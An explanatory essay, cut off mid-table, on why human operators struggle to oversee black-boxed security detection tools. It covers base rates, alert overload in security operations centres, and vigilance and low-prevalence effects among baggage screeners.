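# Why people struggle to oversee opaque security algorithms: operators' cognitive limits and loss of control

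## Black-boxed security tools and the people who work them

Much security work now relies on automated detection tools, which examine a bag, a stretch of network traffic, a face or a traveller's records and flag whatever might be a threat. Usually a person, the operator, must then accept, check or override the tool's output. The operator may be an airport screener looking at X-ray images, a security analyst working through alerts from a computer network, a police officer with the results of a face search, or a border officer with a risk score. This arrangement depends on the operator noticing when the tool is wrong. Psychologists and engineers have studied how well operators do this for more than forty years, first in process plants and cockpits and later at checkpoints, and have found that they do it less reliably than designers hoped.

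Operators struggle to oversee security algorithms partly because their tools are often black-boxed, meaning that operators see the output but not the rule, the data or the threshold behind it. A neural network with millions of parameters is black-boxed in this sense, and so is a short rule that nobody has shown the operator.

### What the operator sees

At airport checkpoints, explosives detectors for cabin baggage typically draw a coloured frame around the part of the X-ray image where suspicious material might be. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) reproduced the screening task for professional screeners in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*. Screeners saw each bag from two angles, sometimes with a red frame on it, and had 15 seconds to click "OK" or "NOT OK". At a real checkpoint, a bag judged "NOT OK" goes to a colleague, who opens it or tests it for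 traces of explosive. Some airports skip the screener's judgement and send every bag that triggers an alarm straight to this second check.

A newer family of detectors uses deep learning to recognise guns, knives and other prohibited items by shape instead of material. CASRA's *Report on Commercial AI Systems* (2023), from a Swiss research centre for aviation security, covers ten vendors of such systems. The usual output is again a coloured box. Most of the products can also display the type of threat, such as a knife or gun, but usually not by default, and few show by default how confident the system is. One reason to leave out the type is that more specific labels are wrong more often. Still, the default display gives the screener little help in judging an alarm. These systems mistake some harmless objects, including long metal bag supports, for knives, and the box looks the same whether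 the object is a bag support or a knife.

Other formats give the operator less information, or somewhat more. According to the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) in California, the detection algorithm in checked-luggage scanners outputs either alarm or non-alarm. For subway checkpoints, *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* compared a danger-or-safe alarm with a four-level warning scale.

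In a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's computer systems, a security tool's output appears as an entry in a queue. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) uses real alarms from a European SOC. A typical alarm lists the traffic's source and destination addresses, the number of hits and the firewall's response. One case consisted of 15 alerts, drawn from 2,034 logged events over four hours, which pointed to a machine scanning the network for openings. Both attackers and security teams run such scans, and this one was a scheduled check for weaknesses by the organisation's own server. The researchers classed the case as trivial for an analyst who knows what the server is for, but worth attention for one who does not.

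For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 practitioners from seven security operations centers (SOCs). The practitioners attributed most of their supposed false alarms to benign triggers, which are alarms correctly set off by activity that has a legitimate explanation. They also counted "black-box alarms and lack of explainability" among the main limits of their tools. *99% False Positives* also recounts a case in which detection worked but the response failed when people had to judge the alarm. In 2013, attackers planted malware in the network of the American retailer Target to steal customers' card data. A detection tool that Target had bought months earlier for $1.6 million caught the malware and raised an alarm. Analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm on to the team in Minneapolis, which took no action.

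Face-search software typically returns a list of candidate photographs, ranked by how closely each resembles the officer's image, and the officer has to pick one or none. The score beside each face measures similarity, but it is easy to misread as the probability that this is the right person. A traveller's risk score reduces booking and travel records to a number or a category, and the officer must decide whether to act on it, often with the traveller present.

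### Where the opacity comes from

In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell (2016) distinguished three sources of opacity in algorithms that classify people and things, such as spam filters, credit scoring and fraud detection: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, observers' lack of technical training, and the way machine learning works at the scale where it becomes useful. The same three sources apply to security tools, though secrecy probably matters more there, since smugglers could use a published threshold to work out how much they can carry.

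Some of the vendors that CASRA surveyed would not disclose their detection or false alarm rates. Those that did mostly reported detection above 80% and false alarms between almost zero and 10%, but each had measured on its own set of items, so an airport cannot compare the figures. Some published research also leaves out performance data. *Can laptops be left inside passenger bags if motion imaging is used*, a 2013 screening study, reports only relative differences because its performance values are security confidential. Huegli and colleagues told their screeners the detector's hit and false alarm rates before the experiment began, but nobody can tell working screeners these rates if the vendor does not disclose them.

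Missing expertise is a different obstacle, because full disclosure does not remove it. A SOC may let its analysts read every detection rule, but this does not help an analyst who cannot read the language the rules are written in. Screeners learn to recognise objects in X-ray images, but few learn the physics behind explosives detectors. Even experts cannot fully explain the decisions of deep learning systems. Vendors train these systems on hundreds or thousands of images for each category of item, which produces numerical weights that no engineer can read to find out why the system identified an item as a knife.

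It would be natural to conclude that complexity is the real problem and that simple tools are safe from it. A very small example shows otherwise. Suppose a scanner takes a single density reading from each bag, and its whole program is one line:

> If the reading is above 40, draw a frame.

Explosives tend to give higher readings than ordinary belongings, but the two ranges overlap, so any alarm threshold will miss some explosives and flag some harmless bags. The threshold determines both how many threats the machine catches and how many false alarms it raises, as the National Academies explain in a discussion of how to test such equipment.

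Even a program this simple is a black box to an operator who sees only the frame, and not the score or the threshold of 40. She cannot tell a borderline bag that scored 41 from one that scored 95, or an unframed bag that scored 39 from one that scored 2. If a technician lowers the threshold to 35 overnight, more frames will appear the next morning and a smaller share of them will mark real threats, but the operator cannot know whether the threshold or the luggage has changed. In psychology's terms, the tool's criterion has moved, while its sensitivity (d′), or ability to tell threats from harmless bags, has stayed the same.

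Operators seldom choose the threshold. Governments or regulators ultimately set the error rates that explosives detectors must meet, according to *Statistical analysis for explosives detection system test and evaluation*. LLNL's two-way output and the screener's red frame both have such a choice built in. Scurich (2022), who studied how to decide on security measures for air passengers, calls the acceptable balance between missed threats and false alarms "an inherently subjective value judgment". An officer who acts on a risk score is applying someone else's judgment of how many harmless travellers are worth stopping to catch one dangerous one, usually without seeing what that judgment was.

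### How often an alarm is right

Four quantities describe a detector at work:

- The hit rate is the share of real threats that the tool flags.
- The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags.
- Prevalence is the share of all cases that are real threats. It belongs to the world and not to the tool.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alarms that are real threats.

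In *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, Cazares (2017) associates the hit rate and false alarm rate with the developer's view of a system, and positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are real threats, with the operator's. (Cazares uses "false alarm rate" differently, to mean the number of false alarms per unit of time, area or distance.) In her hypothetical example, a cargo scanner examines 10,100 items, of which 100 contain a threat. It flags 90 of the 100 threats and 500 of the 10,000 harmless items, so its hit rate is 90% and its false alarm rate is 5%. A developer would be content with those rates, but the operator who opens the flagged cargo faces 590 alarms, 500 of them false, which gives a PPV of 15%.

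The formula that connects the two views is short. Write *p* for prevalence, *h* for the hit rate and *f* for the false alarm rate. Real alarms make up *p* × *h* of all cases and false alarms (1 − *p*) × *f*, so

PPV = *p* × *h* / (*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*).

*Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) gives values for a realistic cabin-baggage detector. The simulated explosives detector had a hit rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 9%, and 4.2% of the test images contained a bomb. It classified about 90% of the images correctly, which researchers in the field consider reliable. Its positive predictive value (PPV) was about 27%, so nearly three in four alarms were false.

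Even that figure makes the tool look too good, because the real prevalence of bombs is far below 4.2%. Huegli and colleagues call the true prevalence of prohibited articles "extremely low". Airports raise it artificially to about 2–4% by projecting stored images of weapons and bombs onto the X-rays of real bags and by sending testers through with dummies. As an illustration, suppose one bag in 100,000 contains a bomb. That rate must still be far too high, because with more than four billion air passengers a year and one bag each, it would mean over 40,000 bombs annually. The table shows the same detector's results for ten million bags at each prevalence.

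| Per 10 million bags | Prevalence 4.2% | Prevalence 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Bags with a bomb | 420,000 | 100 |
| Real alarms | 315,000 | 75 |
| False alarms | 862,200 | 899,991 |
| Bombs missed | 105,000 | 25 |
| Share of all bags judged correctly | 90% | 91% |
| PPV | about 27% | about 1 in 12,000 |

The detector is identical in both columns and its overall accuracy hardly changes, but an alarm is far less likely to indicate a bomb in the right-hand column. An operator there who dismissed every frame without looking would be correct 11,999 times out of 12,000. The absence of an alarm becomes almost perfectly reliable, with one missed bomb in about 364,000 unframed bags. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, since a machine that never raised an alarm would be correct for about 99.999% of bags.

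A better hit rate would barely help. Even if the detector caught every bomb, only one alarm in 9,000 would be real. To make half the alarms real, its makers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 9% to less than one in 100,000. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, reached the same conclusion for computer networks. He imagined a small installation that produces a million log records a day, of which 20 come from intruders. With a hit rate of 70% and one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, about 58% of alarms are real. With one false alarm per 1,000 harmless records, only around 2% of alarms are real, even if the tool catches every intruder record.

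PPVs are often higher in experiments than at work because experiments must include enough threats to measure performance. In the 2025 study by Huegli and colleagues, the detector raised 48 correct alarms and 32 wrong ones, a PPV of 60%. Screeners who ignore or obey such a detector may respond differently to alarms at a working checkpoint. In a SOC, the PPV also depends on what counts as a false alarm. An alert about the scheduled network scan is false if alerts are supposed to identify attacks, but correct if the rule only has to detect the activity it describes. Analysts and vendors who use different definitions can report very different false alarm rates for the same week of alerts.

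### What the operator can do with it

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a five-page paper on process plants and flight decks, is the standard starting point for studying the limits on how well operators can interpret the information they receive. Bainbridge observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, chiefly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Zerilli and colleagues (2019) applied her argument to machine-learning tools and separated four problems within it.

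A security tool may weigh more information, and weigh it faster, than its operator can follow. The operator then cannot retrace the tool's steps in time to change the decision, which is why Bainbridge called the monitor's task impossible.

Operators struggle to stay attentive even when they could follow every step the tool takes. People cannot keep an effective watch for long on a source where very little happens, and Bainbridge put the limit at about half an hour, even for motivated people.

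The attitudinal problem is that operators stop checking a tool after it has performed well for a long time. Zerilli and colleagues confine this problem to tools that are dependable but imperfect, since users stay wary of a plainly bad tool. An explosives detector fits both descriptions, because most of its alarms are false but it is almost always right when it does not alarm.

Operators' skills fade without use, so someone who once did the whole job by hand may be a beginner again when the machine fails. People who join after the machine arrives may never learn them at all.

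Bainbridge was writing about operators who watch an automatic process run. An officer who reads a score and little else is much closer to that position than a screener who inspects every image herself, so the severity of each problem in security work should be measured job by job.

Operators facing these problems can fairly be called helpless in either of two senses. Objective helplessness means being unable to tell when the tool is wrong, or unable to correct it. Researchers can test for it by giving operators cases with known answers. Felt helplessness is an operator's belief that their checking makes no difference, and researchers have to ask operators about it.

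Analysts can judge an alarm correctly without understanding what caused it. Moosmann and colleagues gave 12 full-time analysts six cases from their own SOC and asked them to say whether each was a true or a false alarm and to explain why in writing. The verdict was correct in 83% of answers, but only 39% of the explanations matched the actual cause. The explanations are probably the better measure of what the analysts understood, because someone guessing would get the verdict right half the time but almost never name the cause. The quality of the explanations did not track the analysts' expertise or self-confidence. The sample was small and came from one SOC, and the researchers do not generalise from it. Still, an analyst who is right for the wrong reason could misjudge a later alarm that looks the same but has a different cause, and may feel no less confident.

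An operator can also be competent and still feel useless. Bainbridge described the monitor's job as "very boring but very responsible", with no opportunity to acquire or keep the qualities the responsibility requires. If one bag in 100,000 held a bomb, a screener using the detector in the table would see about 133,000 bags and dismiss about 12,000 false alarms for each bomb the machine correctly framed. She might judge every one of those alarms well and see no result from her work.

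## How many alarms a person can process

Even an operator who judges every alarm correctly needs time for each one, and in many security jobs alarms arrive faster than anyone could judge them. Psychologists have measured some of the limits on how much a person can take in and decide. The rest can be calculated from how often alarms arrive and how many staff are available to handle them.

### The limits on one operator

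When a security analyst opens an alert, she has to keep several facts in mind at once: which machine sent the traffic, what that machine is for, what else it did that night, and whether anyone announced a change to the network. She holds these facts in what psychologists call working memory. The best-known estimate of its capacity, seven items, comes from *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956). Part of Miller's evidence came from a different task, in which people identified single tones, tastes or line lengths and could tell apart only about six or seven levels. Miller suspected that the recurring sevens were "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

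Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, reviewed the later experiments and put the limit at three to five chunks, or about four on average. A chunk is a group of items that are strongly associated with one another and much more weakly with anything else the person has in mind. For example, someone who recognises the FBI, CBS, IBM and the IRS can treat the twelve letters FBICBSIBMIRS as four chunks. People can recall more than four items when they can rehearse them or group them like this.

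Chunking probably explains part of the difference between experienced and new analysts. An analyst who knows the server would see the 15 scan alerts that Moosmann and colleagues used as a test case as a single chunk, "our own scheduled scan". A newcomer would have to keep the addresses, ports and counts in mind separately.

The figure of four is an average, and it varies with the material. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* cites experiments in which people recalled around eight digits and nearly six concrete words, but only four or five colours and one or two shaded cubes. The limit also applies only to what a person has to remember, so an alert that stays on the screen doesn't count towards it. It matters more when the evidence is spread across several windows or the relevant alerts are hours apart. Cowan points out that people struggle to compare each new item in a stream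 with the one three items earlier, because they have to keep updating the set they remember. An analyst looking for a slow attack across a day of alerts has a harder version of that task.

People also seem to make deliberate choices one at a time. Pashler (1994), in *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks*, reviewed experiments in which two signals arrive in quick succession and each needs its own response, such as a key press for one and a spoken word for the other. The second response takes longer when the signals are closer together. At short intervals, bringing them a tenth of a second closer often adds about a tenth of a second to the second response time. Pashler attributes this delay to a bottleneck in which a person can perceive the second signal while still dealing with the first, but cannot choose the second response until she has chosen the first.

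Some researchers think that people share their capacity between the two tasks. Others, according to *Sequential adjustments of task-pair control in dual-task contexts*, think that handling the tasks in turn is a strategy rather than a fixed feature of the mind. The delay was half a second or more in the experiments that *Inter-Individual Differences in Executive Functions Predict Multitasking Performance* describes, which hardly matters for an alert that takes minutes to check. But if the bottleneck carries over to longer decisions, an analyst with two alerts open saves little time by working on both at once.

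Switching between cases can increase the total time, because an analyst who returns to a half-finished case has to reread part of it. If a case takes five minutes and each interruption adds 30 seconds of rereading, one interruption per case adds a tenth to the work. An analyst may also have to move between several tools within a single case. In *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) interviewed 18 SOC analysts and managers and found that none of their SOCs had a single interface for all its tools, although one analyst said they would love to have one.

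Acute stress tightens these limits. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) summarises earlier research in which acute stress narrowed people's attention and weakened their working memory and judgement, although moderate stress helped. An acutely stressed operator can overlook a genuine alert at the edge of her display without anyone noticing. The paper also says that overloading working memory makes processing collapse instead of slowing down. This claim goes further than Cowan's evidence, in which people who had to hold more than four items became slower, less accurate or both.

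### Load and queues

Whether a team can keep up depends on its load:

load = alarms per hour × hours per alarm ÷ number of staff on duty

A team's load is the share of its working time that the alarms would take. If an analyst working alone needs five minutes per alert and receives six alerts an hour, her load is 0.5. At 12 alerts an hour, her load is 1, and she has no time for anything else.

An analyst can fall behind even when the load is below 1, because alarms come in bursts. Suppose a burst leaves her with 12 extra alerts, an hour's work, while new ones keep arriving at the usual rate. At a load of 0.5, she has half of each hour free for the backlog and clears it in two hours. Clearing it takes 1 / (1 − load) hours, which is 10 hours at a load of 0.9 and 100 hours at 0.99. At a load of 1 the backlog never shrinks, and above 1 it grows for as long as the alarms keep coming. A security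 team that runs close to full load can therefore keep up only while nothing unusual happens.

Black-box tools add to analysts' workload because each alarm takes longer to check. Analysts told Alahmadi and colleagues that an alarm often comes with a one-sentence description, while the logic behind it is proprietary. They then have to look up the rule's name, gather other evidence or inspect the raw network traffic, which may be unreadable because of encryption. The interviews did not measure how much time this takes, but if a check took ten minutes instead of five, the workload would double for the same number of alarms.

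Once the load is above 1, the team has to spend less time on each alarm, leave some unread, let software deal with them, or pass them on. Interviewees from companies that monitor other organisations' networks described colleagues who reported a great many alarms to customers to be on the safe side, which left the customers to deal with them.

### Nine people and 115 million alerts

SOCs rarely publish enough data to calculate their load. One exception is the SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois, whose nine members protect thousands of servers. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 115.6 million alerts from the SOC's network monitoring tool, covering 1,329 days between 2018 and 2022. The tool produced an average of 134,738 alerts a day until August 2020 and 24,965 a day from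 December 2020. By then, the SOC had software that automatically blocked some of the offending addresses. This software handled 44.9% of the later alerts, leaving about 13,764 a day.

The table shows what these averages would mean if all nine people worked on alerts for eight hours a day, every day of the year.

| | 2018–2020 | 2020–2022, all alerts | 2020–2022, after automatic blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
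| Alerts per day | 134,738 | 24,965 | 13,764 |
| Time available per alert | about 2 seconds | about 10 seconds | about 19 seconds |
| Load if each alert took one minute | 31 | 5.8 | 3.2 |

These figures understate the load in some ways. Yang and colleagues had no access to alerts from software on individual computers, from partner sites or from other commercial tools. The averages also smooth out peaks, such as the surge of scans in early 2022 by people looking for machines with a newly disclosed flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software.

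In other ways the table overstates the workload, because analysts do not have to read alerts one by one. Many alerts are nearly identical, and an analyst who recognises the pattern can dismiss hundreds together. We can tell from the figures that nobody could have examined each alert individually, but not how many the team never looked at.

This SOC may also receive more alerts than most because it guards an open research network, where legitimate users connect from all over the world. In a survey of 20 practitioners by Alahmadi and colleagues, 45% reported fewer than 5,000 alerts a day. In a 2023 report cited by Conklin and colleagues, Vectra AI, a company that sells detection tools, put the average at 4,484 a day and said that teams could not act on 67% of them. Nine people working eight hours a day would have just under a minute for each of the 4,484 alerts.

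In the later period, only 1,114 of the 14.4 million alerts, about 0.01%, came from successful attacks. A single attack produced 1,101 of these, which inflates even that small share. The other two successful attacks produced 13 alerts between them. One of the two, in which someone misused an internal account to mine cryptocurrency, raised one alert on a day with 24,921 alerts.

In November 2021 an attacker entered a server through a database account that had no password, then used the server to scan and attack other machines. The first alert came at 03:44, two minutes after the break-in. The attack produced 1,101 alerts, while an average machine on this network produced 0.14 in four hours, so it should have been easy to spot. But an analyst did not recognise the attack and cut the server off until 07:11.

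That delay fits a wider pattern in the SOC's incident reports, which go back to 2002. More attacks began outside working hours than during them, but discoveries peaked between 8 and 10 in the morning and were most common on Mondays. The SOC runs around the clock but has fewer people on duty at night, when each presumably faces a higher load. Serious cases also take people away from the queue, and 65% of the 107 reports that name analysts list two or more.

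To keep the number of alerts down, the monitoring tool combines repeated scans from one address into a single alert. This makes the queue easier to get through, but each alert gives the analyst less information. An attacker who scans 200 machines, for example, appears as one line without the list of machines. Yang and colleagues had to search the network's connection logs to recover the targets, which expanded 14.4 million alerts into 49.5 million.

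Even unlimited staff reviewing network alerts would have missed some attacks, because the alerts could not reveal four of the 11 that succeeded between 2018 and 2022. Account holders or other parties noticed those four, which included thefts of small amounts of data.

### Whether false positives are to blame

Fifteen of the 18 people interviewed for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* said that false positives in automatic detection were not a major issue. According to the paper's introduction, none of the interviewees considered them a major issue, contrary to what academics believe, but the percentages that Kokulu and colleagues report imply that one analyst and two managers did. Far more interviewees, 71% of the analysts and 60% of the managers, complained that they could not see which devices were on their network.

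Alahmadi and colleagues partly aimed to examine this finding, and at first their results seem to contradict it. In their survey, 14 of the 20 practitioners agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and only two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts from most intrusion detection systems overwhelming. In later interviews, a lead analyst said that 99% of their team's alarms were false positives, "but we still have to look at them".

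Much of the disagreement goes away once benign triggers are counted separately. Alahmadi and colleagues believe these made up most of that 99%. One interviewee described a rule that flags outdated versions of Java, a common software platform. The rule is always right, but it raises a large number of alarms because many companies run old versions. An analyst who counts only the tool's mistakes as false positives can call them a minor problem and still have far too many alarms.

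The line between the two is not always clear. Another customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a command that deletes part of a database, and attackers sometimes slip such commands into websites, so every sale set off an alarm for this kind of attack. The alarm was a benign trigger of a sort, because the rule matched the words it was written to match, but the interviewee blamed the rule for ignoring context.

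Definitions probably do not explain the whole dispute. Kokulu and colleagues define a false positive as legitimate activity that a system marks as malicious. That would cover many benign triggers, so it is hard to know which meaning their interviewees had in mind. Ten of the 18 interviewees were managers, who may see less of the alert queue. All the participants also adjusted their tools by hand to remove false positives, which may have reduced the problem before the interviews. One manager said that these adjustments could eliminate every false positive, but that the tools would then miss real attacks. Both studies recruited largely through personal or institutional contacts, so neither shows how common each view is across the profession.

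Yang and colleagues could count alerts instead of opinions. With help from two of the SOC's analysts, they sorted the 14.4 million later alerts by cause:

- Benign triggers made up at least 48.9%.
- Failed attacks made up 27.4%.
- The researchers could not explain 23.7%, which may include more benign triggers, real tool errors and even attacks that the SOC missed.

The largest group of benign triggers, 2.7 million, came from outside security companies testing the network's defences with the SOC's knowledge. Another 2.6 million were notices that the monitoring tool had failed to log something. These notices have nothing to do with attacks. Without them, the share of benign triggers would fall to about 31%, which is still a large number of alerts that are correct but serve no purpose.

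Recognising a benign trigger takes local knowledge that even the SOC may lack. The most persistent "attacker" in the data, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the automatic blocking and had never documented. An analyst elsewhere told Alahmadi and colleagues that the team had wasted time on a surge of unusual traffic from a new security tool. Someone had installed the tool without telling them, and the networking team at the next desks did not know about it either.

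Relabelling these alarms does not reduce the workload, because a benign trigger can take as long to check as a tool's mistake. But the label matters when choosing a remedy, because a more accurate detector would not remove alarms that are already correct. Analysts can dismiss those alarms faster if they have an up-to-date list of the organisation's machines and hear about changes in advance, and in some cases they can teach the system to leave them out.

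### Matching alarms to the operator's capacity

The load formula treats an hour of one person's attention as the same whatever the time of day or conditions. Conklin and colleagues propose a system for submarines that does not make this assumption. Its operator would be a Fire Control Technician, a sailor who tracks nearby vessels and plans the use of weapons. The technician would also watch a cybersecurity display for a network of nearly a thousand devices. The display lists signs of malware alongside outdated printer software and faults that the crew cannot repair at sea.

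An AI system would analyse these alerts and write a reasoning trace for each, justifying its classification step by step. Unlike a bare alarm, a trace gives the operator something to check, but the operator also has to read it. At 250 words a minute, a 500-word trace takes two minutes. Reading faster is a poor solution. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate by the researchers Zheng and Meister that people read at 28 to 45 bits a second, and that comprehension suffers above this rate. (A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options.) The operator's verdict, true alarm or false, carries at most one bit, so the operator spends nearly all the time reading and checking before giving it.

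The proposed system would estimate how busy the crew is from data that the submarine already records, without attaching sensors to anyone. It would rate the crew's load as high if, for example, the boat is tracking more than 15 vessels, is at periscope depth or has manoeuvred three or more times in the past hour. A separate estimate of exposure to cyberattack would go up whenever the boat has an active outside connection. The system would then choose among four ways to handle each alert:

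- deal with it automatically and keep a record
- show the operator only the riskiest step of the reasoning
- ask the operator to read the whole trace
- send it to specialists on shore, if the boat can communicate

The system would show the operator more alerts during a quiet period with an open connection, and hold back minor ones while the crew is evading a torpedo and there is no connection. It is important to keep the two estimates separate because an intrusion can be most dangerous when the crew is busiest. In a crowded shallow passage, for example, a system based only on workload would show fewer alerts just when a real attack could do the most damage.

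An attacker who could make the crew look busier might get alerts hidden. Partly for this reason, the designers exclude some signals from their capacity estimate, including how often the display changes. But they include the volume of alerts, which an attacker could presumably inflate. They also acknowledge that an operator who sees only a few preselected alerts may start to approve them without thinking. Their design therefore keeps every hidden trace for later inspection and periodically forces the operator to review some.

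The system is untested, and its thresholds are provisional. Conklin and colleagues' central claim is that conditions on board predict how well people review alerts, which they call a hypothesis. If those conditions add nothing to the AI model's own confidence scores, the proposal only amounts to sorting alerts by risk, which other systems already do.

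## Watching for threats that almost never come

An operator with plenty of time for each case can still miss a threat. She may detect fewer threats as her attention fades during a long watch, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. She may also miss threats because they are so rare, which they call the low-prevalence effect. Bainbridge's half-hour limit is based on research into the vigilance decrement, but studies of professional X-ray screeners suggest that rarity is the bigger problem for them.

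### The clock test

In the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines missed more signals the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked for research on the problem, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter on tank crews and similar teams. The psychologist Norman Mackworth did the research and published his clock test in 1948.

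Participants watched a six-inch pointer move around a plain white face, one step every second, and reported whenever it skipped a step. It skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every 100 movements. Some participants watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours separated by a half-hour break (Shalev, 2022, *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*).

Participants missed more skips after the first half-hour. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports an initial fall in detection of about 10%, followed by a slower decline over the rest of the two hours for those who kept watching. The half-hour break restored performance completely.

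Mackworth also gave some participants a second task. One group had to listen for a telephone while watching the clock, which made them worse overall. After an hour they received a single message urging them to try harder, and their detection rose sharply. Another group had a second display showing an aircraft, and Mackworth told them to expect more signals when the aircraft entered a danger zone. Shalev reports that this warning had no effect.

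*Vigilance and Target Detection* cites Teichner's 1974 estimate that the decline in people's performance when keeping watch is complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and that at least half of it happens in the first 15.

### Why detection falls over time

*Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) describes the two main theories of the vigilance decrement. Resource theory holds that watching uses up a limited supply of attention, so people should decline faster when they have more to inspect. Underload theory holds that people's minds wander because so little happens, so they should do worse when they have less to inspect. Alternatively, people may see the signals as well as before but become less willing to report them, which would mean that their criterion has become stricter while their sensitivity has not changed.

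Researchers can tell these apart by counting false alarms as well as hits. The usual measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose a watcher starts with a hit rate of 84% and a false alarm rate of 16%, which gives a d′ of about 2. An hour later her hit rate is 50%. If her false alarm rate has dropped to 2.3%, d′ is still about 2, and she has only become more cautious. If it is still 16%, d′ has halved, and she really is worse at telling signals from everything else.

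*Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that in many vigilance studies the watchers only became more cautious about reporting signals, perhaps because they gradually learned how rare the signals were. Sensitivity seems to fall only in very demanding tasks, where signals are faint, events come quickly or watchers must remember earlier events. Buser describes the typical decline differently, as fewer hits, more false alarms and slower responses, which would mean that sensitivity falls. The two accounts may concern different tasks, but I would not treat the question as settled for vigilance in general.

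Underload theory fits the evidence less well. People's performance declines more steeply when events come faster, and their detection is worse at fast rates even when the share of events that are signals stays the same. They also often report distress and a heavy workload afterwards, which seems inconsistent with idleness. Resource theory has a problem too, because it is hard to see how one telephone message could restore an exhausted supply of attention, unless Mackworth's participants had been holding some back.

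Studies of complicated displays have produced contradictory results. When Jerison asked people to monitor three displays at once, their performance declined from the first signal onward. Adams and his colleagues had people monitor six to 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decline, although their participants missed signals throughout.

### Missing what is rare

A skip of Mackworth's pointer lasted only a moment, so anyone who glanced away could miss it. Glancing away matters less with X-ray images because, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, people who screen images can usually keep each one in view until they choose to move on.

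People miss targets more often when the targets are rare. In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues had people search images of simulated baggage. The searchers missed 7% of the targets when targets appeared in half the images and 30% when they appeared in 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers have since found the same effect in searches for letters, road hazards and signs of cancer. Training does not prevent it, since radiologists and officers of the US Transportation Security Administration show it too, as *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes.

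Most of the effect comes from a stricter criterion. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons of low (1–30%) and medium (40–60%) prevalence from 29 publications. Searchers' criterion was 1.8 standard deviations stricter at low prevalence, a very large difference. Their sensitivity differed by only 0.13 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

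The size of the criterion shift is less certain than its existence. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which may mean that journals favoured striking results. Caruso and colleagues also had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified. Most of the low-prevalence conditions lay between 2% and 5%, with few below 1%, so there is little evidence at prevalences as low as that of real bombs.

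The term "stricter criterion" covers two changes in behaviour. Searchers want more evidence before they call an object a threat, and they give up sooner when they have found nothing. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look directly at fewer objects per image when targets are rare. Both changes reduce hits and false alarms, so they look alike in the statistics. But telling a screener to be more suspicious of what she sees would not help her find a knife she never looked at.

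Becoming stricter about what counts as a threat is rational for someone who only wants to make as few mistakes as possible. When nearly every bag is harmless, nearly every possible mistake is a false alarm. But the policy is bad for security, because missing a bomb does far more harm than opening a harmless bag.

Threats are even rarer among the bags an automated detector does not mark, more than three times rarer in the earlier example. A screener who is supposed to catch the detector's misses therefore searches at a lower prevalence than she would without the detector.

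### Screeners past the half-hour

European rules let screeners inspect X-ray images for at most 20 minutes, then they must take a 10-minute break or change tasks. An airport security expert whom Buser consulted said the limit probably comes from laboratory research on vigilance. Airports would like longer sessions because many are moving image inspection to separate rooms, and staff lose time walking to and from the checkpoint.

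Buser and her colleagues first tested longer sessions in a simulation. Seventy-one professional screeners inspected images of cabin baggage for 60 minutes, looking for guns, knives and homemade bombs. One group took a 10-minute break after every 20 minutes, and the other worked straight through. Each screener did the test twice, some weeks apart, once with threats in 50% of the images and once in 12.5%.

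Neither group got worse over the hour. Sensitivity rose slightly after the first 20 minutes and then stayed level. Breaks made no difference to sensitivity, but screeners who worked without them reported more distress. Screeners did adjust their criterion. After the first 20 minutes, they raised more false alarms when threats were common and fewer when threats were rarer. They seem to have needed to experience the prevalence before adjusting to it, even though the researchers had told them what it was beforehand.

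The experiment's result on prevalence depends on how sensitivity is measured. Measured by d′, screeners were more sensitive when threats were rarer, although they also decided faster. Buser considers it implausible that they became both faster and better, and attributes the result to the assumption behind d′ that the evidence varies as much among images with threats as among harmless ones. She used a related measure, d<sub>a</sub>, which allows the evidence to vary more among images with threats. However, her team estimated how much more by comparing the two prevalence conditions, so the experiment cannot independently show that prevalence does not affect sensitivity. The finding that screeners maintained their performance for an hour is more reliable, because neither measure showed a decline.

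Missing a threat in a simulation harms nobody, and even a threat prevalence of 12.5% is far higher than at an airport. The team therefore ran a four-month field study at an international airport, where screeners inspected real cabin baggage from a remote room. The 22 screeners in the study group could work for up to 60 minutes and stop earlier if they felt tired, while 19 others kept to the usual 20 minutes. The researchers analysed 1,170 of the longer sessions, which included about 250,000 images. The X-ray machine had inserted a fictional threat into more than 6,000 of these images, so the researchers could calculate hit rates.

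| | Study group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
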